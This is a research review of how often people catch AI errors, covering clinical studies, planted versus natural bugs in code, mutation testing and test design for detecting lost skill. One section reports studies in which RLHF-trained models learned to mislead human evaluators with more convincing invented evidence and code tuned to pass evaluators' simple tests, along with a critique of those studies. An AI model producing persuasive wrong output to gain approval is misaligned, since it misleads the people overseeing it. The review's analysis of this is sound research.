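Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists would resist wrong advice when reading mammograms, which are breast X-rays. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each image they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system but was really part of the experiment. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

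| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, correct suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | d′ (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

For these approximate d′ values, a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as a catch, and a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion counts as a false alarm. The inexperienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions about as often as they departed from correct ones, so by this measure they couldn't tell the two apart. The measure somewhat understates their ability to spot errors, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category counts as having missed the error.

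This result is much more alarming if many of the suggestions were far from the truth. BI-RADS category 2 means a benign finding, 3 a probably benign one, and 5 one that is highly suggestive of cancer. On a borderline image, a competent radiologist might accept a 3 in place of a 2, but accepting a 5 would be a serious misreading. The percentages Sánchez reports count both as errors. If most of the suggestions were only one category off, the experiment shows that radiologists accept plausible errors, but they might still have rejected blatant ones.

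The drop of about 60 points among inexperienced radiologists also probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice. They scored 79.7% with correct suggestions and might have scored lower with none, so part of the drop may be only the loss of that help. Sánchez adds that the ratings had no consequences and that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than the suggestions in the study, which were wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

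People may defer just as readily to wrong advice from sources other than AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Explanations may not help much. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations based on the images gave no significant protection.

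AI errors can still mislead doctors who have had general training in AI. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with a language model available. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice that some of the doctors received on three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped.

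Clinicians also let natural errors through. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Of these recommendations, 67 (58%) ended up in the final records. The clinicians may not have caught the other 48, because they could have ignored a recommendation without noticing that it was harmful. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the system. Although these results don't make the recommendations safe, they illustrate that a missed error often does no measurable damage.

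### Sending a faulty draft to a patient

Some primary-care doctors now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this work. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area received 18 messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers examined whether the doctors edited out these errors before "sending" the replies.

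The errors were factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the error adequately, depending on the draft. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent the draft without editing it. So for each faulty draft, four to eight doctors edited the text but didn't adequately fix the error. Researchers who took any edit as a sign of careful checking would overestimate how many errors the doctors caught.

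The doctors missed each of the four errors at about the same rate, although some were inaccuracies and others omissions. Four errors are too few to establish that the two kinds are equally hard to catch, but the result doesn't support the common view that omissions are much harder. The seriousness of the errors didn't make the doctors notice them either. Medical Economics describes the errors as critical, yet 75% of participants considered the drafts safe.

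### Why omissions can be hard to catch

The argument that omissions are harder to catch rests mainly on clinical notes. AI systems can now transcribe a consultation and write the note, which the clinician then reviews. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of such systems. In one test of transcription, an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day became one to wear it for at least ten minutes.

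An orthodontist who reads "ten minutes" in a note has a good chance of noticing that it makes no sense. To catch an instruction the system left out, the orthodontist would have to remember giving it or check the note against a list of what it should contain. This is harder at the end of the day, and harder still for a colleague who wasn't at the consultation.

O'Kane and colleagues give this as a reason omissions may be particularly hard to spot, but they don't report separate detection rates for omissions and other errors. They report that about 1.47% of the sentences in the systems' notes contained hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the conversation, and that the notes omitted clinically relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the hallucinations, 44% were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared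 with 16.7% of the omissions.

That works out to about 0.65 serious hallucinations per 100 note sentences and 0.58 serious omissions per 100 transcript sentences. A transcript usually has more sentences than the note, so an average consultation may well produce more serious omissions than serious hallucinations, even though each omission is less likely to be serious.

Reviewing a note helps. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those notes were meant to follow the speaker's words. A note that summarises a consultation has to leave most of it out, and the reviewer must decide which cuts were mistakes. AI-drafted replies to patients can also leave out things that matter. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed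 clinical context in a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary-care message conversations. A doctor who doesn't know the patient may not realise that the context is missing.

An AI system that marks suspicious areas on medical images can also fail to mark a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. As in the colonoscopy study, the readers also had to find something in the patient rather than in a text. Still, it is some of the most direct evidence that people miss more when an AI fails to mention a problem than when they work alone.

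### Two experiments with office work

Omissions also went largely unnoticed in an experiment by the consulting firm Accenture and researchers at MIT. The participants were 140 Accenture research staff, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, a commentary by the firm's chief responsible AI officer (Chakraborty, 2024). They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, using as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. They also received the prompts that had produced the drafts, so they could check for omissions.

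*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the fullest account. One group received plain ChatGPT drafts. A second group received drafts with orange highlights on statements that might be untrue and blue text underneath listing what ChatGPT had left out from the prompt. A third group also received purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and other sources.

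| What participants received | Omissions detected |
|---|---|
| Plain draft | 17% |
| Possible errors and omissions marked | 54% |
| Possible errors, omissions and matching text marked | 48% |

Participants with plain drafts missed five out of six omissions. Even when the missing material was listed under the draft, participants dealt with only about half of it. Some may have read the list and decided the summary didn't need a particular item, which the researchers would have counted as a miss if they judged detection from the finished summaries.

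The highlights helped less with false statements. The group with plain drafts missed 31% more errors than the groups with highlighted drafts in the first task, but only 10% more in the second. Marking the matching text as well added 43% to the average time in the first task and 61% in the second, without an evident benefit.

The researchers also planted some errors without highlighting them, but the article doesn't report separately how many of those errors people caught. That figure would be useful because people who see some errors highlighted may assume the rest of the text is correct. A tool could then raise the overall detection rate while making people worse at catching what it doesn't mark, as may have happened to the mammogram readers.

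All three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of which errors to look for. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that the MIT researcher Gosline takes this as a sign of overconfidence. It could also mean that the highlights helped people find errors without teaching them anything. If so, their detection rate would fall again as soon as the highlights were removed.

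Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the plan that an AI system presents before it writes. They recruited 214 people online from Britain and the United States, in many lines of work, and gave them five writing tasks, each with a plan and a finished draft. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. The plan for analysing product reviews had an incorrect step, the plan for reorganising a city council's minutes lacked an essential step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. Participants then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

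The experiment can't show which kind of error is hardest to catch, because each kind appeared in only one task. The product reviews and the draft based on them came to about 1,500 words, compared with fewer than 600 for the news article and its summary, so people could have missed an error in the longer task because they had more to read. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about which kind is harder to catch.

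The researchers mainly wanted to know whether questions about the plan would make people more careful. In the simple comparison, participants judged the AI's work most accurately after being asked what assumption lay behind one of its steps, and least accurately after being asked what would happen if a step failed or changed. They were also less accurate on tasks with an error than on tasks without one.

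A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gave the opposite result on both points, although the paper describes the order of the groups as consistent. The reversal is so complete that the second analysis may have swapped accurate and inaccurate judgements. That is only a guess, but the contradiction makes both sets of accuracy figures hard to rely on.

### Comparing the misses

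Across these studies, the share of errors that people missed ranges from about a quarter to more than four fifths.

| Error | Who missed it | Share missed | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side confusion in a radiology report | 12 radiologists | 27% | Not reporting the error |
| Omission in a radiology report | The same 12 | 38% | Not reporting the error |
| Wrong date, number or unit in a radiology report | The same 12 | 45% | Not reporting the error |
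| Wrong suggestion for a mammogram | 27 radiologists | 55% to 80%, by experience | Giving any wrong rating |
| Harmful recommendation in a clinic | Kenyan clinicians | 58% | Including it in the final record |
| Cancer that the AI did not mark | 10 screening readers | 61% | Not finding the cancer |
| Inaccuracy or omission in a drafted message | 20 primary-care doctors | 65% to 75%, by draft | Not correcting it adequately |
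| Omission in a company profile, nothing marked | Accenture research staff | 83% | Not detecting the missing material |

Omissions have both the highest rate in the table (83%) and one of the lowest (38%). The radiologists were looking for errors, and the missing finding was often in another part of the same short report. Accenture's staff were writing summaries and had to compare a draft with a prompt to find what was missing. The difference may therefore have more to do with the task than with omissions themselves.

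People missed wrong recommendations more often than most slips in radiology reports. This is consistent with the idea that people find it hard to reject a confident conclusion, but the two kinds of study differ too much to establish this. For example, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust in their system before it made errors, while the radiologists who proofread reports had no particular reason to trust the reports.

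Averaging the rates would be meaningless because they are shares of different things, such as planted errors, mammograms or doctors. The proportion of faulty material also varied, from 8% of the consultations in Kenya to half of the reports in Guangzhou, and people probably look harder when they keep finding errors. Doctors who noticed an error in a drafted message but corrected it badly were counted as having missed it, while radiologists only had to report an error.

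A ranking of error types is more reliable when it comes from a single study in which the same people see every type in similar documents. Of the studies here, only the one by Shen and colleagues meets that condition with more than a few errors of each type. Even in that study, the share of errors missed varied less by error type (27% to 45% across five types) than by reader (6% to 64% across twelve radiologists).

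## Do planted errors resemble the errors AI systems make?

Planted errors can differ from the errors an AI system makes itself. When OpenAI researchers compared bugs that people had inserted into code written by ChatGPT with bugs ChatGPT had made itself, the inserted bugs differed in kind, were more severe, and were harder for people to catch. But the comparison included only natural bugs that somebody had already noticed, so it doesn't show that inserted bugs are harder to catch than the full range of ChatGPT's errors.

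Planted errors make a reader's answers easier to score. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors compared written reviews of the same code. They often disagreed about which review was better when the code was ordinary low-rated code. They agreed considerably more often when the code contained an inserted bug and they had a description of it.

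### Two sets of bugs in ChatGPT's code

OpenAI collected the bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out problems in code. The contractors came from the pool of people who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

For the planted set, contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to introduce subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They then had a model review the altered code three times and were supposed to confirm that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for the models and for themselves to find.

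The natural set consisted of programming answers from ordinary rating work. A rater had given each one a low score and clearly explained what was wrong.

Contractors then reviewed code from both sets without AI help. They took a median of about 50 minutes per answer and could run the code and consult manuals, so they had a much better chance of finding a bug than someone skimming a chatbot's reply. But ChatGPT and CriticGPT each caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

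The researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets using ratings of how comprehensive the contractors' reviews were. Reviews of code with natural bugs got better ratings, which suggests that those bugs were easier to catch. But the rating form asked whether a review had missed any "clear and severe problems", so a review could get a good rating despite missing a trivial bug, but not a serious one. Since the planted bugs were also more severe, some of the apparent difference in difficulty may be a difference in severity.

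CriticGPT's training results are evidence that the planted and natural bugs were of different kinds. Its training data consisted mostly of planted bugs, and it improved more on those than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. They list the difference between planted bugs and natural errors as one of the study's key limitations.

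Individual planted errors can still be realistic, even ones that may look like textbook examples. When someone asked GPT-4 for a function that opens files only inside a permitted folder, it wrote a check that tests only how the file path begins.

### How each selection step changes the difficulty

Both of OpenAI's sets went through several selection steps. The last column of the table gives each step's probable effect on how hard the remaining bugs are for people to catch.

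| Selection step | Set | What it leaves out | Remaining bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor has to think of the bug and explain it | Planted | Bugs that are hard to locate or describe | Easier |
| A model has to miss the bug at least once in three tries | Planted | Bugs the model reliably catches | Harder |
| A rater has to notice the problem and describe it clearly | Natural | Bugs that people overlook or can't explain | Easier |
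| The answer has to be at least half Python | Both | Bugs in other languages | Unclear |

Natural errors can look much easier to catch than they are when a study includes only errors that a person has already noticed. Suppose an AI system makes 100 obvious errors, each of which a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 100 obscure ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, a first reviewer catches 80 obvious errors and 20 obscure ones. A second reviewer with the same chances, shown only those 100 errors, catches 64 of the obvious ones and 4 of the obscure ones, or 68%. Shown all 200 errors, the second reviewer would catch 50%.

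Requiring a model to miss the bug has the opposite effect. If the model has a 99% chance of catching a bug on each try, the bug has only about a 3% chance of passing the filter. At 90% per try, that chance rises to 27%, and at 50% it is 88%. If a collection starts with equal numbers of bugs the model catches 90% of the time and bugs it catches half the time, the filter would leave about three of the harder bugs for every easier one. The shift may be larger in practice, because a contractor can keep revising a bug until it passes.

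This filter selects bugs that are hard for a model, which may not be hard for people. A model may recognise the misuse of an obscure library function that few programmers know, yet miss an edge case that a careful person would test. McAleese and colleagues say that the filtered bugs were also harder for the research team, so the two kinds of difficulty probably overlap. A different model might still have produced a set easier or harder for people.

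### Finding the errors that people overlook

Researchers can partly avoid the bias in natural errors by not relying on unaided readers to find them. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person rechecked the answer with its comments. In 24% of these cases, the person confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without AI comments, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

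These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general. CriticGPT also reports problems that don't exist, and these false reports may have led some people to lower a rating. But the result suggests that ordinary rating misses many natural errors, and that a set of errors built from what raters notice will leave these out.

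Another way to find errors that AI systems make is to run tests on their code. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT make many attempts at difficult programming competition problems that already had test suites, and paired a solution that passed with one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. They were less accurate on harder problems, and with enough attempts from ChatGPT, the researchers could assemble pairs that people struggled to tell apart.

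These were ChatGPT's own errors, and nobody had to find them by reading the code. But the method works only where a program can check whether an answer is correct, and it misses any bug the tests don't catch. The researchers needed so many attempts because ChatGPT rarely solved the hard problems, so the errors come from tasks near or beyond the limit of its ability. They may not be representative of the errors it makes in routine work.

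### Traces left by planting

Planted errors can also be easier to catch than natural ones, because the researcher may change one statement and leave others that contradict it. Suppose a correct AI answer gives Mont Blanc's height as about 4,800 metres, or 15,800 feet. If the researcher changes only the first figure to 4,500, an attentive reader can catch the error by converting the units, without knowing anything about the mountain. A system that produced 4,500 metres by mistake would more likely have added a matching figure of about 14,800 feet.

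McAleese and colleagues checked whether traces of editing made their planted bugs easy to detect. They trained models of several sizes to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, so the alterations probably left no crude clue such as odd formatting. Larger models did better, but they may have either recognised the bugs or detected traces of human editing too faint for the small models.

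The researchers suggest training models to insert the errors, so that the altered code is closer to what the system normally writes. This might remove stylistic traces, but it wouldn't necessarily produce the errors the model makes in ordinary use. A model asked to falsify an answer often starts from the correct one and changes part of it. When it errs on its own, it may not have the correct answer, and the rest of its reply may depend on the mistake. Researchers still have to check what the model inserted, because Gemini often failed to produce a real error when Don-Yehiya and colleagues had it damage creative writing.

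### Do artificial bugs stand in for real ones?

Software researchers faced the same choice long before AI systems wrote code. To measure how well a set of tests catches bugs, they need programs with known bugs. Known real bugs are scarce, so many researchers use mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change made automatically. A mutation tool might replace `>` with `>=`, delete a statement, or reverse a condition.

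Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real bugs and with bugs planted by hand. The real bugs were 38 faults from Space, a program of about 5,900 lines developed at the European Space Agency. Ten people had planted the other bugs in seven much smaller programs, trying to make the bugs as realistic as possible. For each program, Andrews and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of 100 test cases and calculated what share of the bugs each set exposed.

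| Programs | Other bugs in the programs | Average share of those bugs exposed | Average share of mutants exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Real | 77% | 75% |
| Seven small programs | Planted by hand | 63% to 93%, by program | 90% to 99%, by program |

In the program Space, tests exposed mutants and real bugs about equally often. In the small programs, tests exposed hand-planted bugs less often than mutants, by 6 to 34 percentage points. On average, 14% of the available test cases exposed a given real bug in Space, while 3.5% exposed a given hand-planted bug. Andrews and colleagues conclude that mutants can represent real bugs, while bugs chosen by people may be too hard to detect and make a testing method look worse than it is.

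The hand-planted bugs were hard to expose at least partly because the people who built the set filtered them. They discarded about 38% of the proposed bugs as too easy, meaning that 350 or more test cases exposed them, and another 18% as too hard. In a pool of 4,000 test cases, 560 would have exposed a bug as easy to expose as the average real one in Space, so the filter would have removed it. The result therefore doesn't establish that people naturally invent bugs that are too hard.

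All 38 real bugs also came from one program, Space, which was much larger than the seven others, so Andrews and colleagues could not compare real and hand-planted bugs in the same program. They argue that the real bugs weren't easier to expose than the hand-planted ones simply because Space had better test cases, since mutants were generally harder to expose in Space than in the small programs. They think Space's size explains the difference in mutants, but they had too few programs to test this. Their argument about test cases is reasonable, but 38 bugs from one program are weak evidence for a general rule.

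Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used a broader collection of 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. For 73% of the bugs, a test that exposed the bug also exposed a mutant that the earlier tests had missed, so tests written to catch mutants might have caught those bugs too.

Part of that success comes from running more of the program. The new test exposed additional mutants in 94% of cases when it ran code that the earlier tests had not reached, and in 59% when it reached no new code. Across all the generated test sets, those that exposed more mutants also tended to expose more real bugs, and the amount of code they ran did not explain this.

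The other 95 bugs had no matching mutant. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of them. In one, a programmer had used a function that finds the first full stop in a name instead of the one that finds the last. They could think of no suitable automatic change for the remaining 63, about one in six of all the real bugs. A later study, *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023), compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real bugs. By its stricter standard, about half of the bugs had a closely matching mutant, but only about one mutant in ten closely matched a real bug. A large set of artificial bugs can therefore cover many real bugs even when most of the artificial ones don't resemble any real bug.

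The "real" bugs were also a filtered sample. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They excluded 343 because the old code no longer compiled, 399 because no test reproduced the bug, and 80 because they couldn't separate the fix from other changes, which left 30%. The collection could not include bugs that nobody had found or that developers had fixed without writing a test.

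These studies measured what tests expose, which may differ a lot from what people notice. A reviewer may skip a line because it looks familiar, while a test runs the program regardless of how the code looks. People also wrote the programs, and their mistakes may differ from those of an AI system. Mutants might therefore substitute very well for real bugs in software testing but poorly in a test of human readers.

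### Can training make natural errors more convincing?

Even a faithful collection of natural errors can become outdated if newer systems make errors that are harder to notice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train many AI systems, could plausibly cause this. People rate answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the system learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook some kinds of error, training may reward the system for making them.

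Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and the other solved programming problems. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

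| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models were barely more accurate after training, but people accepted their wrong outputs 18 to 24 percentage points more often. These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't seem to try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the story questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

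Wen and colleagues also describe how the errors changed with training. Before training, the story model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about the economics of scientific publishing because the statistics seemed to support it. The faulty programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic. They often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas faulty programs from before training usually failed the first.

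That last change follows fairly directly from the experiment's design. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. In effect, they trained it to pass the kind of check the evaluators used. They defend this reward as realistic, and it correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

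A more serious objection concerns the story questions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. During training, the program cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story.

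Under these conditions, the system had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the system could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the system ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the setup with the general reward model, one of the three. They supplied the full stories, switched to the newer model Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that it was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. The missing text wasn't the only factor. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

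Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Real raters are often short of time, but the paper mentions neither the cut-off texts nor the withheld stories, and presents its setup as ordinary practice, so readers could not have known that the reward model was usually guessing.

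Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that the setup had cut off about a third of the programming problems too. They accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their work undermines the use of these figures as an estimate of what normal RLHF does.

The evaluators' judgements are still informative. The evaluators could read the whole story, and they accepted wrong answers from one version of the model much more often than wrong answers to the same questions from the other. So natural errors on the same task can be much harder or easier to catch depending on how developers trained the system. A further experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that the reward matters. When they rewarded the models for actual correctness, the wrong outputs misled people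 far less often.

Wen and colleagues also tested an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed output. In earlier work, this kind of detector reached a nearly perfect AUC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. On the programs from the RLHF model, the detector did little better than guessing. The two models differ in many ways, and the detector may have responded to the trigger more than to the faults. Still, a method that worked very well on planted errors failed on errors the model had not been deliberately trained to make.

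### Estimating the natural mix

A set of planted errors can also be unrepresentative because it contains the wrong proportions of each kind. One example is the Guangzhou radiology study, which planted many errors that confused left and right. The mix of errors that AI systems make can also change quickly. Recent models rarely invent citations, so a set that copied the 2023 mix would now contain far too many invented citations.

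The current mix of AI errors is hard to measure because whoever looks for errors finds some kinds more easily than others. Planted errors can help correct for this. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used them this way to study mistakes in 2,500 published papers on AI. The method would also work for errors in AI output.

The researchers built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and used natural errors to find out how often its objections were justified. They reviewed all 316 of its objections to 60 papers in which it had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). This method couldn't measure how many mistakes the checker had missed, because nobody knew how many the papers contained. So they also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of those.

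The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of these are real, and the real ones make up 60% of all the mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5. Of the mistakes it flagged, 54.0% were in mathematics and 31.4% in the text, but it had caught 66.7% of the planted mathematical mistakes and only 55.9% of those in the text. Adjusting for these catch rates, and for those in the two smaller categories, lowers mathematics to about 50% of all mistakes and raises text to about 35%.

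With only 90 planted mistakes, the differences between categories could easily be due to chance. The share of justified objections may also differ in papers without a potentially serious flag. Most importantly, the correction assumes that the checker catches natural mistakes as often as planted ones of the same category. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately varied the difficulty of the planted mistakes, from simple miscalculations to errors that require advanced mathematics, but they had no way of knowing whether natural mistakes have the same mix. If natural mistakes are harder for the checker to find than planted ones, the average paper contains more than 6.5 mistakes.

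## How hard must a probe be to reveal a loss of skill?

A test needs the fewest answers to reveal a loss of skill when about half of the people catch each probe. In the example below, probes that almost everyone or almost nobody catches need about eleven times as many answers to reveal the same loss. If people have lost only one checking skill, probes that test a different one won't reveal the loss.

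### A model of skill and difficulty

People who design exams often use item response models, which place a person's skill and a question's difficulty on the same scale. The simplest version, applied to probes, is:

P(catch) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

P(catch) is the probability that a person catches a probe, θ (theta) is the person's skill, b is the probe's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. Someone whose skill equals the probe's difficulty has a 50% chance of catching it. The chance is 73% if their skill is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because probes differ only in b.

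Suppose people's skill falls from 1.0 to 0.5 after a year of relying on AI. The table shows the model's predictions for five probes.

| Probe | Difficulty (b) | Caught before | Caught after | Fall in points | Responses needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | −3 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 1.1 | about 2,800 |
| Fairly easy | −1 | 88.1% | 81.8% | 6.3 | about 500 |
| Middling | 0.75 | 56.2% | 43.8% | 12.4 | about 250 |
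| Fairly hard | 2.5 | 18.2% | 11.9% | 6.3 | about 500 |
| Very hard | 4.5 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.1 | about 2,800 |

The last column gives the number of independent responses that each of two groups must supply for an 80% chance of a significant difference (80% power) in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the detection rates are p₁ and p₂, the number is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

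The blatant probe's one advantage is that results near 100% vary less by chance. The bracketed part of the formula is therefore about eleven times smaller for the blatant probe than for the middling one. But the fall is also about eleven times smaller, and the formula divides by the square of the fall, so the blatant probe still needs about eleven times as many responses.

A probe that either 88% or 18% of people catch at the start needs only twice as many responses as one of medium difficulty, so researchers don't have to achieve medium difficulty exactly. This helps because a probe's difficulty is hard to predict before a pilot test.

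A loss of half a unit is realistic. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI condition solved 57% of these in the first experiment, compared with 74% for the others, and 71% compared with 77% in a larger replication. On the model's scale, these gaps are about 0.8 and 0.3. The first is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants could easily pass that check if they had the AI.

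### Many answers from few people

The 250 responses per group in the example must be independent, but one person's answers are usually correlated because a careful reader tends to catch most of the probes and a careless one tends to miss most of them. If each person judges ten probes, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the researchers need about 475 responses per group instead of 250, which means 48 people instead of 25. Testing the same people before and after reduces the problem, since each person's general level of skill largely cancels out. Liu and colleagues compared groups, but they first averaged each person's three answers so that each person counted once.

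Pedersen and colleagues, whose Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no loss of skill, dealt with repeated cases by including the individual doctor in their statistical model. Their sample size is a bigger problem. They planned 688 colonoscopies per phase for each of two groups, experienced and inexperienced doctors, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35% in the share of procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm. By the formula above, that takes about 1,370 colonoscopies per phase, which the trial reaches only if the two groups are combined. But its main question was about each group separately, and with 688 per phase, each group had only about a 50% chance of showing a real change of that size.

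The last phase included 476 colonoscopies by inexperienced doctors, so the chance was even lower for them. The combined estimate is more informative than the two separate findings of no significant change.

### Why very hard probes are worse than very easy ones

In the table, the blatant probe and the very hard probe need the same number of responses. This holds only if nobody catches a probe by accident, but someone who objects to many things will sometimes object to an error without recognising it.

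Suppose people mark 10% of all items as wrong for no good reason. They then catch 12.6% of the very hard probes before the loss and 11.6% afterwards. The fall is still about one percentage point, but the results vary much more by chance, so the researchers need about 16,000 responses per group instead of 2,800.

A small change in people's readiness to object can also look like a loss of skill. If they become slightly more trusting and wrongly mark only 8% of error-free items, detection of the very hard probe falls by about two points with no loss of skill, twice the fall that the real loss produces. A drop on very hard probes is therefore weak evidence of lost skill unless the test also counts false alarms.

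Even a drop that survives this check mostly reflects the few people who could catch such errors in the first place. In the example, 100 responses per group would be expected to yield about three catches before and two after, so one expert having a bad day could account for the difference. A general loss of skill should be much easier to see on probes of medium difficulty. If those show no drop, the likelier explanations are chance or the loss of some specialist knowledge.

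Inattention causes a similar problem for blatant probes. If people carelessly overlook 4% of items instead of 2%, their detection rate for blatant errors will fall by about two percentage points, again more than the loss of skill would lower it. So when detection of blatant errors falls slightly, researchers should first suspect that people are paying less attention.

### When blatant probes show no change

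If people catch as many blatant errors as before, they are still reading the material and still know the basics. A very large loss of general skill is also unlikely. But with 250 responses per group, the blatant probe in the example has an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if skill falls by about 1.4 units or more. A loss of 1.4 units would cut detection of the middling probe from 56% to 24%. A study that relied on blatant probes could easily miss a serious decline and report that people's skills were intact.

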